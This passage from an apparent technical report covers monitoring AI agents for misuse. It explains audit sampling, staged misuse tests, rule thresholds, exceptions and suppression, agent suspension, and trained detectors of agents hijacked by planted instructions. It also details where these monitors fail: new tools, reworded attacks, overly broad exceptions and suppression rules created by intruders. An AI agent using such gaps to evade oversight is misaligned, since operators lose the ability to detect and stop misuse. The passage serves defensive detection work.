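Even if an audit of 299 unflagged sessions finds no misuse, up to 1% of the company's 9,896 unflagged sessions could still be misuse. That would be about 99 missed cases a day, and the detector's recall could be as low as 4%. The actual rate in the example is one missed case in 9,896, or about 0.01%. To establish a limit that low, auditors would have to check almost 30,000 sessions and find no misuse, which would take about 15,000 hours at half an hour per session. They would also have to recognise misuse whenever they saw it.

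It is more efficient to sample some sessions more heavily, such as those that scored just below the threshold or opened sensitive files. The team then has to weight each session correctly when it estimates the total. It also still needs a small random sample of all other sessions, because the detector may give some kinds of misuse a very low score.

Testing with planted cases takes far fewer sessions. The team stages misuse with harmless data and counts how many cases the detector flags. If the detector catches all 59 cases, the team can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of cases like them. If it catches 24 of 30, recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 92%.

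A team tends to stage the misuse it has already thought of, so the detection rate it measures may not hold for other kinds. Axelsson noted that in a large US government test of intrusion detectors, detection rates fell sharply for attacks that were new to the detectors. It would help if someone other than the rules' author designed the staged cases, and if those cases covered all four sources of misuse.

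Reconstructing past incidents tests detection against real misuse. Yang and colleagues compared the supercomputing centre's alerts with its reports on 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. The network alerts missed four, including the theft of a small amount of data and a phishing campaign from a compromised account. Account owners discovered two of the four, and other people or tools found the rest.

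Four in 11 is a false-negative rate of 36%, but with so few attacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 69%. The true rate may well be higher than 36%, because an attack that nobody discovered has no incident report. Reconstruction also depends on keeping the records. For two of the other seven attacks, reports mentioned alerts that the researchers could not find in the log.

A practical programme would probably plant test cases regularly to check that known misuse still triggers alerts, and audit a small random sample of activity to look for kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of. Incident reports can supply new test cases. After the centre missed an account that was secretly mining cryptocurrency, it wrote a rule for that activity, and the rule caught a later case.

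### Published error rates for agent rules

No published study appears to report false-positive and false-negative rates for call-volume, failure and unusual-resource rules on real agent logs. In the closest test, King and colleagues recorded 4,047 staged sessions with 17 kinds of attack and ran the default rules of Falco, an open-source threat detector for Linux and cloud systems. The rules triggered almost as often on harmless sessions as on malicious ones, and their AUROC was about 0.57, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

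Falco's default rules look at operating-system activity and were not written for agents' tool calls, so this result doesn't show that rules designed for agents would do as badly. But in the same data, typical malicious and harmless sessions looked the same on the most informative operating-system measurements, and differences appeared only in roughly the top 10% of values. A rule based on a simple count of such activity would probably catch only the most extreme attacks.

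Results from similar rules on other kinds of accounts vary too much to estimate how often the rules would err on AI agents. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) tested simple rules on two artificial datasets of access to health records, in which about 20% of sessions were anomalous. The rules caught none of the anomalies in one dataset and about 48% in the other. *From Noise to Signal* ran standard login rules on a test machine, but the failed-login rule triggered only six times, too few to estimate an error rate.

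*Trackly* (2026) reports much better results on artificial data about website users. Its rule for more than 50 actions in under a minute caught 188 of 200 planted cases, and its rules together caught 1,955 of 2,000. The paper gives a false-positive rate of 2.25%, but the 45 "false positives" behind that figure are the planted cases that the rules missed, so 2.25% is the false-negative rate.

Anthropic's figure of 0.4% for harmless actions blocked comes from real agent activity, but it is the error rate of a language model. A simple rule could have a very different error rate on the same calls.

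## Combining and tuning rules in operation

Nobody appears to have published error rates for these rules on real agent logs, so a company has to measure them on its own logs. The example company from the last section runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, five of which are misuse. It wants to use three rules, one each for call volume, failed and denied requests, and unusual resource access.

### From first draft to routine use

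The work starts with a log that the agents cannot alter. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends using write-once storage for records that auditors will rely on, and removing personal information before storing an entry. A draft posted with the IETF, the internet standards body, proposes linking log entries so that any later change is detectable. The logs also need to be in one place because, as Microsoft points out, a team cannot correlate activity across isolated logs.

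AWS suggests keeping operational logs for 30 to 90 days. A team that does so can test a new rule on at most three months of history, so it should save any known cases of misuse separately.

The next step is to run the rules silently. Microsoft's *Create a custom analytics rule from scratch* explains how to do this in Microsoft Sentinel, a service that collects logs and runs detection rules. A built-in test shows how many results a rule would have produced in its last 50 runs. For an hourly rule, those runs cover only about two days, so the test could easily miss a weekend job. The team can then let the rule raise alerts without opening "incidents", the cases that analysts investigate.

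AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* advises collecting two to four weeks of data for a baseline. Microsoft says Sentinel's machine-learning rules typically train for 7 to 21 days. Either period can miss month-end work.

During the silent run, it helps to set the thresholds low and save the count or score behind each alert. An investigator then labels a random sample of alerts as misuse or harmless, and can use the same labels to estimate precision at any higher threshold. If four of 100 sampled alerts are misuse, the estimated precision is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 10%. Labelling the sample takes 50 hours at half an hour per alert. A sample of this size is enough to distinguish a rule with 4% precision from one with 40%, but not from one with 6%. The team also needs staged misuse to estimate how much the rule misses, because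 the sample contains only sessions that the rule flagged.

The team can use these results to choose thresholds that suit its costs and the time its analysts have. It makes sense to switch on alerting for one rule at a time, so that it is obvious which rule caused a sudden flood of alerts.

The team will need to retune the thresholds when an agent's tools, model or tasks change. A new tool changes which resources the agent normally uses, while a new model may only change how many calls the agent needs for the same work. AWS recommends comparing unusual activity with recent deployments. It also suggests updating the baseline weekly for agents in development and monthly or less often for stable ones. Just after a change, the old baseline is wrong and the new one has too little data, so the team can temporarily use limits from similar agents and rely more on rules that need no baseline, such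 as alerts on access to decoys.

romarsia (2021), a former Microsoft employee, wrote that balancing missed threats against false alerts can take up to 60% of the time spent creating a detection.

### What AWS and Microsoft advise on thresholds

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* warns that generic thresholds cause either false alarms or missed detections, because normal activity varies greatly between types of agent. It suggests counting outgoing emails and retrievals across customers for a support agent, commands and code commits for a coding agent, and queries and joins between tables for a data-analysis agent.

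Microsoft's *Create custom analytics rules for agent anomaly detection* similarly says that the company's ready-made rules cover known attack patterns, but that an organisation has to write its own rules for departures from its agents' normal behaviour, then adjust the thresholds using real data. Both companies sell monitoring services, and neither gives error rates with this advice. But the advice fits Barman and colleagues' finding that, on office computers, a single limit for every machine produced the most false alarms.

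AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* also recommends, as starting values, a warning at two standard deviations from the baseline and a critical alert at three. For sudden bursts of tool calls, it suggests a threshold of three times the usual rate. These limits are meant to catch runaway costs. They adjust to each agent's average but can still produce very different numbers of false alerts.

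The table applies them to the earlier fleet of 500 agents, whose hourly call counts have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20. The last column uses the negative binomial distribution from the section on call volume, which has the same mean and standard deviation but more very busy hours.

| Threshold | Calls an hour | False alerts a day, normal distribution | False alerts a day, negative binomial |
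|---|---|---|---|
| Mean + 2 standard deviations | 80 | 270 | 520 |
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 100 | 16 | 120 |
| 3 × mean | 120 | Fewer than 1 | 27 |

A team should therefore treat AWS's values as a first draft and check them in a silent run.

### One alert or several

Suppose that the volume, failure and resource rules have false-positive rates of 1%, 0.5% and 2%, and recalls of 40%, 30% and 50%. If the rules trigger independently, the chance that at least one of them flags a harmless session is:

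1 − (0.99 × 0.995 × 0.98) ≈ 3.5%

The chance that the volume and failure rules both flag it is 0.01 × 0.005, or 0.005%. You can calculate recall the same way.

| The company investigates if | False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Recall | Misuse cases found a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule triggers | 3.5% | 346 | 79% | 4.0 |
| At least two rules trigger | 0.035% | 3.5 | 35% | 1.8 |
| The volume and failure rules both trigger | 0.005% | 0.5 | 12% | 0.6 |
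| All three rules trigger | 0.0001% | 0.01 | 6% | 0.3 |

If the volume and failure rules make unrelated mistakes, slightly more than half of the alerts from requiring both would be real, which would help where reducing false alerts is a priority. But a harmless retry loop raises both the number of calls and the number of failures, so the actual share could be lower.

If 0.3% of harmless sessions contain such a loop, and every loop triggers both rules, the joint false-positive rate is about 0.3% instead of 0.005%, even though neither rule is less accurate on its own. The company would get about 30 false alerts a day instead of one every two days, and only 2% of the alerts would be real.

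If we don't assume independence, the joint rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.5%, the lower of the two separate rates. The figure of 0.005% is therefore close to the best case. The estimate for "any rule" is much safer, because the true value must lie between 2% and 3.5%, and overlap can only reduce the number of false alerts.

The silent run gives a better estimate, because the team can count how many sessions triggered both rules. Counting identical requests only once, as suggested earlier, should reduce the overlap. Misuse can also trigger rules together, for example when a hijacked agent searches for salary data and is refused access several times. The team therefore also needs to measure the combination's recall on staged cases.

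### Weighted scores and the order of events

A weighted score gives each rule a number of points and raises an alert when the total reaches a threshold. One way to choose the points is to divide a rule's recall r by its false-positive rate f and take the logarithm:

w = log10(r / f)

The volume rule is 40 times as likely to trigger on misuse as on a harmless session, so it gets 1.6 points, the base-10 logarithm of 40. The failure rule's ratio is 60, so it gets 1.8. Adding the points is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, which would make a session that triggers both rules 2,400 times as likely under misuse, but this again assumes that the rules trigger independently. With the retry loops included, both rules trigger on 12% of misuse sessions and 0.3% of harmless ones, so the true ratio is about 40. The score therefore gives the failure alert its full 1.8 points even when it adds no evidence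 to the volume alert.

Hand-chosen weights can allow for known overlaps. For example, the company might give one point for high volume, two for repeated failures, two for an unusual resource and another two if that resource is sensitive, and raise an alert at four points. A retry loop scores three and raises no alert. Repeated failures plus an unusual resource score four, and so does an unusual sensitive resource by itself.

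If sensitive data is involved in half the misuse that triggers the resource rule and in one in 50 of the rule's false positives, this score has a recall of about 33% and produces five false alerts a day. Requiring any two rules to trigger has a slightly higher recall of 35%, but would produce about 32 false alerts a day, including those from the retry loops. The score would miss a bulk download of ordinary files that the agent has never used before, because that earns only three points.

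Rules can also use the order of events, as the earlier rule for a run of failures followed by a success does. A narrower version could raise an alert only when an agent's first successful use of a sensitive resource comes within ten minutes after its refusals. If harmless refusals and first uses occur in random order, requiring the refusals to come first removes about half of the false alerts from that combination. However, it also misses misuse in which the agent reaches the sensitive resource before any refusal. If two services' clocks disagree by a few seconds, the log may show the events in the wrong order.

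Published rules for human accounts use the same methods. The collection at detection.fyi includes one rule that flags more than two identity alerts on the same account in a short time, and another that flags an identity alert followed by an attempt to register a new device. Elastic, a search and security software company, has a "building block" rule that collects risky sign-ins to compare with other activity, but isn't meant as a detection on its own. An agent's first use of an ordinary file could also be a building block, since it happens too often to investigate but is useful in a score.

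### Exceptions and suppression

An exception makes a rule ignore certain activity, such as an overnight file migration. Microsoft describes two ways to add one in Sentinel. An analyst can create an automation rule that closes matching incidents and records the reason. The automation rule expires after 24 hours by default, which reduces the risk of missing real misuse later. An engineer can instead change the detection rule, which allows more precise exceptions but usually makes them permanent.

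Precise exceptions are easy to get wrong. One of Microsoft's examples is meant to exclude events only when a particular address and a particular user appear together. The code keeps an event only if the address is different and the user is different, so it excludes every event with either one. The "and" should be "or". If a company copied this pattern for a migration agent and a storage system, its rule would ignore everything the migration agent did in any system and all other agents' activity in that storage system.

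Many teams keep exceptions in a separate list that several rules share. NVISO's *Detection Engineering* (2025), by a security company that manages its rules as code, explains that if a team updates a list by deleting and re-creating it, any rule that uses the list will fail if it runs in the meantime. During that gap, permitted items can trigger false positives and known threats can go undetected. NVISO wrote a script that changes individual entries instead.

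Suppression reduces repeated alerts by pausing a rule after it raises one. Sentinel can pause a rule for up to 24 hours, but this leaves a large gap in detection because the rule stops for every agent. If a rule would otherwise raise ten false alerts a day at random times, a two-hour pause after each alert will keep it off about 45% of the time, and a 24-hour pause about 91%. Grouping an agent's alerts into one incident, which can hold up to 150 alerts in Sentinel, is safer because the rule keeps running for every agent.

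An analyst's verdict can work like an exception. In Microsoft's service for monitoring agents, "confirm safe" tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity, while "dismiss risk" clears the current alert but lets similar activity raise another. Dismissing the risk seems the better choice when an agent did something unusual for a good reason that may not apply next time.

Every exception should have an expiry date, a written reason and an owner who decides whether to renew it. The team should also monitor new exceptions, because an intruder could create one to hide their activity. Palo Alto Networks' *An Azure Suppression Rule was created* (2026) documents an alert for new suppression rules in the company's security product.

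Regression tests check that a change has not broken something that worked before. To test detection rules this way, the team replays saved sessions and compares the alerts with the expected results. The migration exception needs at least three tests. The ordinary migration should raise no alert. The migration agent reading salary data should raise one, and so should another agent copying thousands of files from the same storage system. The rule with the mistaken "and" would fail the last two tests.

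Each saved session needs a copy of the baseline from when the session was recorded. Otherwise a resource that was new during the incident may count as familiar in the replay, and the test will fail even though the rule still works. The tests should also include harmless cases, such as retry loops and month-end jobs, so that a change meant to catch more misuse does not bring back old false alarms.

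### Matching the response to the evidence

Not every alert justifies stopping an agent. A company can respond more strongly as the evidence improves.

| Response | Example of suitable evidence | Cost if the agent is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Record the event | One denied request | Storage |
| Notify an analyst | Repeated failures and an unusual resource | About half an hour of investigation |
| Slow the agent down | A sudden rise in calls to ordinary files | Late work |
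| Ask for approval | An unusual request that may fit the task | An interruption |
| Suspend the agent | A login with a decoy credential | Stopped work, possibly in other systems too |

Approval works only if the person reads the request, so it is best to save it for unusual and important actions.

Let S be the cost of suspending a harmless agent, D the damage that immediate suspension would prevent, and p the probability that an alert is real. By the same reasoning as for alerts, suspension is worthwhile if:

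p > S / (S + D)

If interrupting a harmless session costs $2,000 (S) and stopping a misused one prevents $8,000 of damage (D), automatic suspension is worthwhile only when more than 20% of alerts are real (p). The weighted score narrowly meets this threshold, at about 25%. Combining high call volume with failed authentication yields only 2%, because the retry loops also trigger alerts. Suspending sessions automatically on that combination would interrupt about 30 harmless sessions a day, costing $60,000 and preventing about $4,800 of damage.

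D includes only damage that would happen after the alert. The eight calls in the invented log took 11 seconds, so a rule that runs every hour would suspend the agent long after it had read the archive. Suspension is more useful against misuse that continues for hours, such as a slow export of customer records. Stopping only the suspicious session can lower S, unless the agent's credential may have been stolen.

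Microsoft's monitoring service rates each agent's risk as low, medium or high. *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents* describes a standard policy that automatically blocks high-risk agents. Organisations can choose to block medium-risk agents too. *Design Conditional Access Posture for Agents* explains that blocking is the only control available, because an agent cannot complete the extra login check that a person could. A company that wants an approval step has to build it elsewhere, for example in the agent's own software.

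Microsoft advises testing a blocking policy in report-only mode before enforcing it. It also says the policy doesn't affect legitimate agents, but this is true only if the service never rates a harmless agent as high risk. Companies that use Microsoft's separate "agent user" accounts, which can have mailboxes and attend meetings, need a second policy for those accounts.

In its guidance on containment, AWS recommends that the company's software first save the agent's memory, active sessions and pending work, then revoke its credentials, then notify any systems that depend on it so they can switch to a fallback. Stopping the agent's process isn't enough, because someone could restart it with the same permissions. AWS also recommends letting staff override the automatic process, requiring more than one person to approve the agent's return, and testing the procedure every quarter. Elsewhere,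 AWS advises keeping backup systems and staff for essential work while agents are offline, which should reduce the disruption from a mistaken suspension.

### CodeAD: rules written by a language model

Writing and maintaining rules by hand takes experts a lot of time. Huang and colleagues tested CodeAD, a system meant to automate some of this work. It uses a language model and labelled logs to write detection rules as short Python programs, which then run without the model.

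CodeAD divides the log into windows of 20 entries and groups similar windows. It gives the model five normal and five abnormal windows that resemble each other, and the model writes a program to tell them apart. If the program fails on any of the ten windows, the model repairs it. CodeAD then tries the program on the remaining training windows of the type it is supposed to recognise. If the program recognises too few, perhaps because it looks for one particular network address, the model revises it. Finally, CodeAD discards any program that misclassifies even one window of the opposite type in a separate validation set.

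The CodeAD paper compares CodeAD with eight other detectors on three public sets of logs, two from supercomputers (Blue Gene/L and Thunderbird) and one from a small Hadoop computing cluster. Each set was split into 60% for training, 10% for validation and 30% for testing. The table shows precision followed by recall for CodeAD using GPT-5 mini, a simple rule based on three standard deviations, and AdaptiveLog, which uses a language model during detection.

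| Detector | Blue Gene/L | Hadoop | Thunderbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAD | 96.2% / 89.4% | 100% / 94.7% | 99.3% / 77.5% |
| AdaptiveLog | 92.3% / 92.7% | 92.2% / 91.7% | 81.9% / 81.7% |
| Three standard deviations | 38.8% / 99.9% | 44.6% / 100% | 19.6% / 95.1% |

The simple rule found almost every problem, but more than half of its alerts were false. CodeAD raised far fewer false alerts but missed more problems, including over a fifth of those in Thunderbird.

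Writing the rules cost about $4 per dataset. Once written, they processed 155,129 Thunderbird windows in about ten minutes without a graphics processor. Across the three datasets, they took on average 3.2% as long as AdaptiveLog. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, depended heavily on the choice of model, ranging from 31.5% to 87% across 14 models on Thunderbird.

These logs record system failures rather than misuse, so the results may not carry over to agents. CodeAD also needs labelled examples of abnormal activity, and few companies have many confirmed cases of agent misuse. It treats any window that matches none of its rules as normal, which reduces false alerts but would probably let new kinds of misuse go undetected.

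The rules for normal activity also run first, and a match ends the check, so one that is too broad would act as a permanent exception and hide misuse from every other rule. For Thunderbird, CodeAD wrote 80 rules for normal activity, averaging 53 lines each, so a reviewer would have to read more than 4,000 lines of code.

Huang and colleagues suggest using CodeAD after an incident to draft new rules from the relevant logs, which engineers would then review. A company that tried this on agent logs could put the drafts through the same silent run and replay tests as rules written by people.

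## Detectors trained on records of agent behaviour

CodeAD uses labelled logs to write rules that people can read. A trained detector instead scores each new session with a statistical model fitted to past sessions. Training determines how much a refused request affects the score, but the team still chooses which fields the model reads, which sessions it learns from and what score raises an alert.

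### How four kinds of detector read one session

Logistic regression is the simplest kind. It multiplies each measurement of a session by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This works much like the hand-weighted score in the last section, except that training chooses the weights. A program adjusts them until known misuse tends to score higher than harmless work. Suppose that a company's labelled sessions produced this formula:

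z = −5 + 0.05 × calls + 4 × share of calls refused + 1 × resources new to the agent

The invented invoice session has eight calls, three refusals and four new resources, so z is 0.9 and the score is 0.71. With the same refusals but no new resources, the score would be 0.04. Unlike a counting rule, which uses one total at a time, logistic regression can combine several signals that are weak on their own.

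The score depends on how common misuse was in the training data, so it can differ from the chance of misuse in daily operation. If half of the training sessions were misuse, a score of 0.71 would mean about a 5% chance of misuse in a company where 2% of sessions are misuse.

A recurrent network reads the calls in order. It keeps a list of numbers that summarises the session so far and updates the list after each call. In a common type, the gated recurrent unit, each number h changes like this:

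h(new) = g × c + (1 − g) × h(old)

Here c is a value computed from the latest call and the old summary. The formula is the same as the moving average for call volume, but the network calculates a new g, between 0 and 1, at every call. One event can therefore affect the summary for a long time while another barely changes it. After the last call, the network computes a score from the summary.

A recurrent network can learn from the order of calls, which a count doesn't capture, so it can treat a payment right after reading an email as more suspicious than an email sent after a payment. But if the network is given only tool names, the misuse in the invoice session would be hard to detect. The agent queries databases and reads files both before and after it turns to personnel data, so the tool names barely change.

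An autoencoder learns from normal sessions, so it needs no examples of misuse. It compresses each session into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the session from that list. Training reduces the reconstruction error. The error is usually large for sessions unlike those in training, so a large error raises an alert. Unlike a call count, this method can reveal an unusual step in a session of ordinary length. *LumiMAS* (2025) applies it to logs from multi-agent systems.

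*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) combined an autoencoder with a check on whether the steps suit the user's task. The test used 1,000 normal sessions and 836 copies of normal sessions into which GPT-5 had inserted one to three wrong steps, such as searching for new apps while changing a customer's phone contract. The detector had a precision of 94% and a recall of 91%. On a separate validation set, the autoencoder's reconstruction error alone gave an F1 score of 0.75, the task check alone 0.82 and both together 0.92.

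Those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 5%. At that rate, precision would fall from 94% to about 27% if only 2% of sessions were abnormal. The inserted steps were also mistakes rather than misuse. Advani reports recall of 86% and 92% on two outside collections, but neither contained any harmless sessions, so a detector that flagged everything would have achieved 100% recall.

The detector also performed worse on longer sessions. Its F1 score fell from 0.96 for sessions of two to five steps to 0.87 for those of 11 or more, because it compresses every session into 128 numbers, whatever its length. Half of the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded had at least 25 tool calls. However, the detector took only about 32 milliseconds per session, while the language models in the same test took more than half a second.

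A text classifier uses the words in the log, including the arguments and results of each call. One standard method, TF-IDF, gives a word more importance if it appears often in this session and less if it appears in many others. Logistic regression then learns a weight for each word. The classifier can detect the planted instruction itself, which counts of calls or refusals cannot do. However, it needs the full text, which many teams leave out of their logs for privacy.

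| Detector | What it reads | What it can find that a count cannot | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Counts and ratios | Several weak signals together | Labelled misuse |
| Recurrent network | Calls in order | A suspicious sequence | Labelled misuse and familiar tools |
| Autoencoder | The steps of a session | A step that does not fit | A clean history |
| Text classifier | Words in calls and results | Planted instructions | Labelled misuse and full text |

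### AgentDrift, AgentDojo and the audit of earlier tests

The most thorough comparison of trained detectors for hijacked agents is *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026). It tests versions of three of the four kinds of detector on two public collections of sessions, leaving out the autoencoder.

For *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) used a language model to build a collection of 12,536 synthetic sessions in which agents handle email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. The detectors' training data came from this collection.

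| Type of session | Number |
|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless work | 4,000 |
| Harmless work that resembles an attack | 1,500 |
| Failed attack, where the agent ignored the planted instruction | 1,500 |
| Successful hijacking | 5,536 |

In some hijackings, every step after the planted instruction serves the attacker. In others, the agent obeys for a step or two and then recovers, or continues its task for a while before obeying. Some harmless work resembles an attack, such as handling a genuine security warning. *DriftNet* (2026), which presents a detector by the same two researchers, estimates that 99.6% of AgentDrift's labels are correct.

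AgentDojo is an older set of tasks for testing whether planted instructions can redirect agents. Abbasi and colleagues used 2,294 hijacked sessions and 392 harmless ones, recorded from five OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models doing these tasks. They scored 4,987 failed attacks separately. The sessions come from real models in a test environment, and one version of GPT-4o produced 81% of the hijacked ones.

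One logistic regression uses ten measurements of behaviour, including the number of calls, the variety of tools and the share of calls whose tool names suggest a change, such as "send" or "delete". A second adds a count for each tool. The recurrent network uses the sequence of tools and the same ten measurements, and a TF-IDF classifier uses the full text.

They also rebuilt DriftNet's design because its code was not public. In this design, an existing language model converts each step, including its text, into numbers that represent its meaning, and a small network then processes the steps in order.

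For each of these detectors, Abbasi and colleagues set the threshold at the score that 80% of the hijacked training sessions reached, and did not change it afterwards. A company would also have to choose a threshold before knowing which new sessions are misuse. Choosing the best threshold on the test data would make any detector look better than it would be in use.

They audited 11 earlier evaluations and found less realistic test conditions. In test sets with both normal and abnormal sessions, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the data, and none of the 11 varied that share. Six included no test on data from another source, and only one included attackers who adapt to the detector. The researchers found these evaluations through targeted searches rather than a systematic review, so they may have missed some.

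Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. The logistic regression with tool counts has a precision of 7.6% when attacks have a 2% share. With the same threshold, it would have a precision of about 77% if that share were 45%, roughly the level in the published tests of *DriftNet* and *Trajectory Guard*.

### High AUROC, mostly false alerts

The table gives results on AgentDrift's test sessions, with precision and alerts recalculated for a prevalence of 2% using the formula from the section on false alarms. The last two rows show results for language-model reviewers that follow AlignmentCheck, a set of instructions published by Meta. They needed no training on either collection and used their own rule for raising alerts.

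| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, behaviour only | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 294 |
| Logistic regression, behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 203 |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 58 |
| Text classifier | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% | 15 |
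| Reviewer using Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 233 |
| Reviewer using Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 324 |

This detector has an AUROC of 0.879 but raises about 12 false alerts for every real one. AUROC does not depend on how common hijacked sessions are, and a detector can rank most hijacked sessions above most harmless ones while still flagging a fifth of the harmless ones.

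The recurrent network's alerts are about three times as likely to be real, but it caught only 68% of the hijackings. Its threshold should have caught 80%, but it fell short because hijackings the network had not trained on tended to get lower scores.

The rebuilt DriftNet design did almost as well as the text classifier, with an AUROC of 0.998 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Later tests showed that the way AgentDrift was made probably helped both.

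Precision also depends on how closely the harmless sessions resemble attacks. The logistic regression with tool counts flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of those that resemble attacks. At 2% prevalence, its precision would therefore be 11.7% if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks. The detector also flagged 21.8% of failed attacks, which a company might want to know about even though the agent did nothing wrong.

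Short hijackings are especially hard to find from a session's totals, because one or two steps hardly change them. Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested a logistic regression on surface features of the sessions. It caught 88% of the hijackings in which the agent served the attacker until the end, 23.1% of the delayed ones, and only 8.2% of those in which the agent soon recovered.

The results are worse when misuse is rarer. In the example company, which has five misuse cases among 10,000 daily sessions, the logistic regression with tool counts would catch about four cases and raise about 1,900 false alerts. Only 0.2% of its alerts would be real, below the 0.25% needed to make an alert worth investigating given the company's costs. The recurrent network would catch 3.4 cases and raise about 450 false alerts, so about 0.75% of its alerts would be real. Investigating them all would be just about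 worthwhile, but would take more than 220 hours a day.

### When an agent gets new tools

A company's agents keep gaining tools, so their logs will include tool names that were not in the detector's training data. Abbasi and colleagues measured how familiar the tools were with tool coverage, the share of calls that use a tool seen in training. They lowered coverage gradually by hiding randomly chosen tool names in the test sessions and leaving everything else unchanged.

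| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Logistic regression, behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The ranking of the three detectors reverses when an agent uses only tools that are new to them. The order changes somewhere between 78% and 48% coverage (the share of calls that use known tools), so a detector that wins a standard test may already have lost its advantage when about half of an agent's calls use new tools. Losing a usable threshold is probably the more urgent problem for a security team, because a recurrent network that flagged one in 22 harmless sessions would come to flag nearly three in four.

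The cause is that the detectors' training included no unknown tools. The recurrent network has a slot for unknown tools, but no training session used it, so the values stored there are arbitrary. They happen to push harmless sessions strongly towards a "hijacked" classification.

When every tool is new, the logistic regression's tool counts are all zero. Standardizing these counts turns the zeros into a fixed amount that is added to every session's z. In tests that removed a whole field of work, such as banking, this amount was between 1.65 and 1.90, which multiplies the odds of misuse implied by the score by five to seven, even if the agent has done nothing unusual.

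Adding the same amount to every score raises the number of alerts but doesn't change which sessions score highest. The ranking gets worse because the model learned its behaviour weights in combination with tool counts, and those weights work less well alone than weights learned from behaviour only.

The researchers removed most of this weakness by replacing 20% of the tool names with "unknown" while training the recurrent network, so that it learned to work without them. When none of the tools were familiar, this raised its AUROC from 0.674 to 0.794. Its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage, and its AUROC with familiar tools did not fall.

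A detector's threshold can fail in a new field of work even when none of its inputs are untrained. The rebuilt DriftNet design reads tool names as ordinary words, so it can still use a name it has not seen before. When the researchers removed one field of work from training and tested on it, the detector still ranked sessions well, with an AUROC above 0.90 in all five fields. But its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 10.6% in web tasks, and its recall fell to 34.5% in banking.

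Abbasi and colleagues used 200 unlabelled sessions from the new field to reset the threshold and bring the number of alerts back to its earlier level, but this helped only partly. The logistic regression with tool counts still flagged 22% to 31% of harmless sessions on average, and the recurrent network's recall fell to between 12% and 27%.

No two fields in AgentDrift share a tool, so removing a field is an extreme test. When the researchers held out one group of tasks at a time in AgentDojo, adding tool counts did not consistently make logistic regression worse. A company that adds one tool to a familiar set should expect a much smaller effect.

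An operator can calculate tool coverage from its own log without labelling any sessions, and a sharp drop would be a reason to recheck the threshold. A rule that flags any tool the agent hasn't used before also raises extra alerts after such a change, but the investigator can see why.

### Moving a detector to other sessions

Abbasi and colleagues also trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo. To check that AgentDojo's hijackings were detectable at all, they trained detectors with the same designs on some of AgentDojo's user tasks and tested them on others.

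| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, behaviour only | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Logistic regression, behaviour and tool counts | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Recurrent network | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Rebuilt DriftNet design | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Text classifier | 0.520 | 0.996 |

After training on AgentDrift, every detector did about as well as guessing. The logistic regression with tool counts flagged 22.4% of harmless sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones. The text classifier flagged no sessions.

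New tools explain part of this failure. Only seven of AgentDojo's 67 tools appear in AgentDrift, and 7.5% of the calls used a tool seen in training. But the text classifier and the rebuilt DriftNet design handled new tools well within AgentDrift, so their failure must have another cause.

A likely cause is that these detectors learned patterns in how AgentDrift was written. Its generator used a different template for each type of session. For example, the text "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary harmless training sessions but fewer than 5% of hijacked ones. A detector can therefore use the year to tell the two groups apart, even though it has nothing to do with misuse. Removing all the digits changed the text classifier's AUROC by at most 0.001, because many other words also differ between the templates.

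In AgentDojo, five fixed pieces of attack text appear in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no harmless ones. A rule that searched for those strings reached an AUROC of 0.998, better than any trained detector in the table. But the same strings appear in 94.7% of the failed attacks, so the rule detects attempts, whether or not they succeed. It would also miss an attack that was worded differently. Simple rules, like trained detectors, can score well on a test by relying on text specific to that test.

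The two collections differ in tools, attacks, source and definition of a successful attack, so the test can't show how much each difference contributed to the near-chance results. It covers only one pair of collections and one direction of transfer, so the results may not hold for every pair. The 392 harmless AgentDojo sessions are also a small sample.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found a similar problem when comparing 15 ready-made classifiers that check each tool result for planted instructions before the agent reads it. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in a collection called BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data included text from BIPIA. Another detector, Prismor, caught 72.2% of AgentDojo's attacks and 15.2% of those in a set of customer-service tasks.

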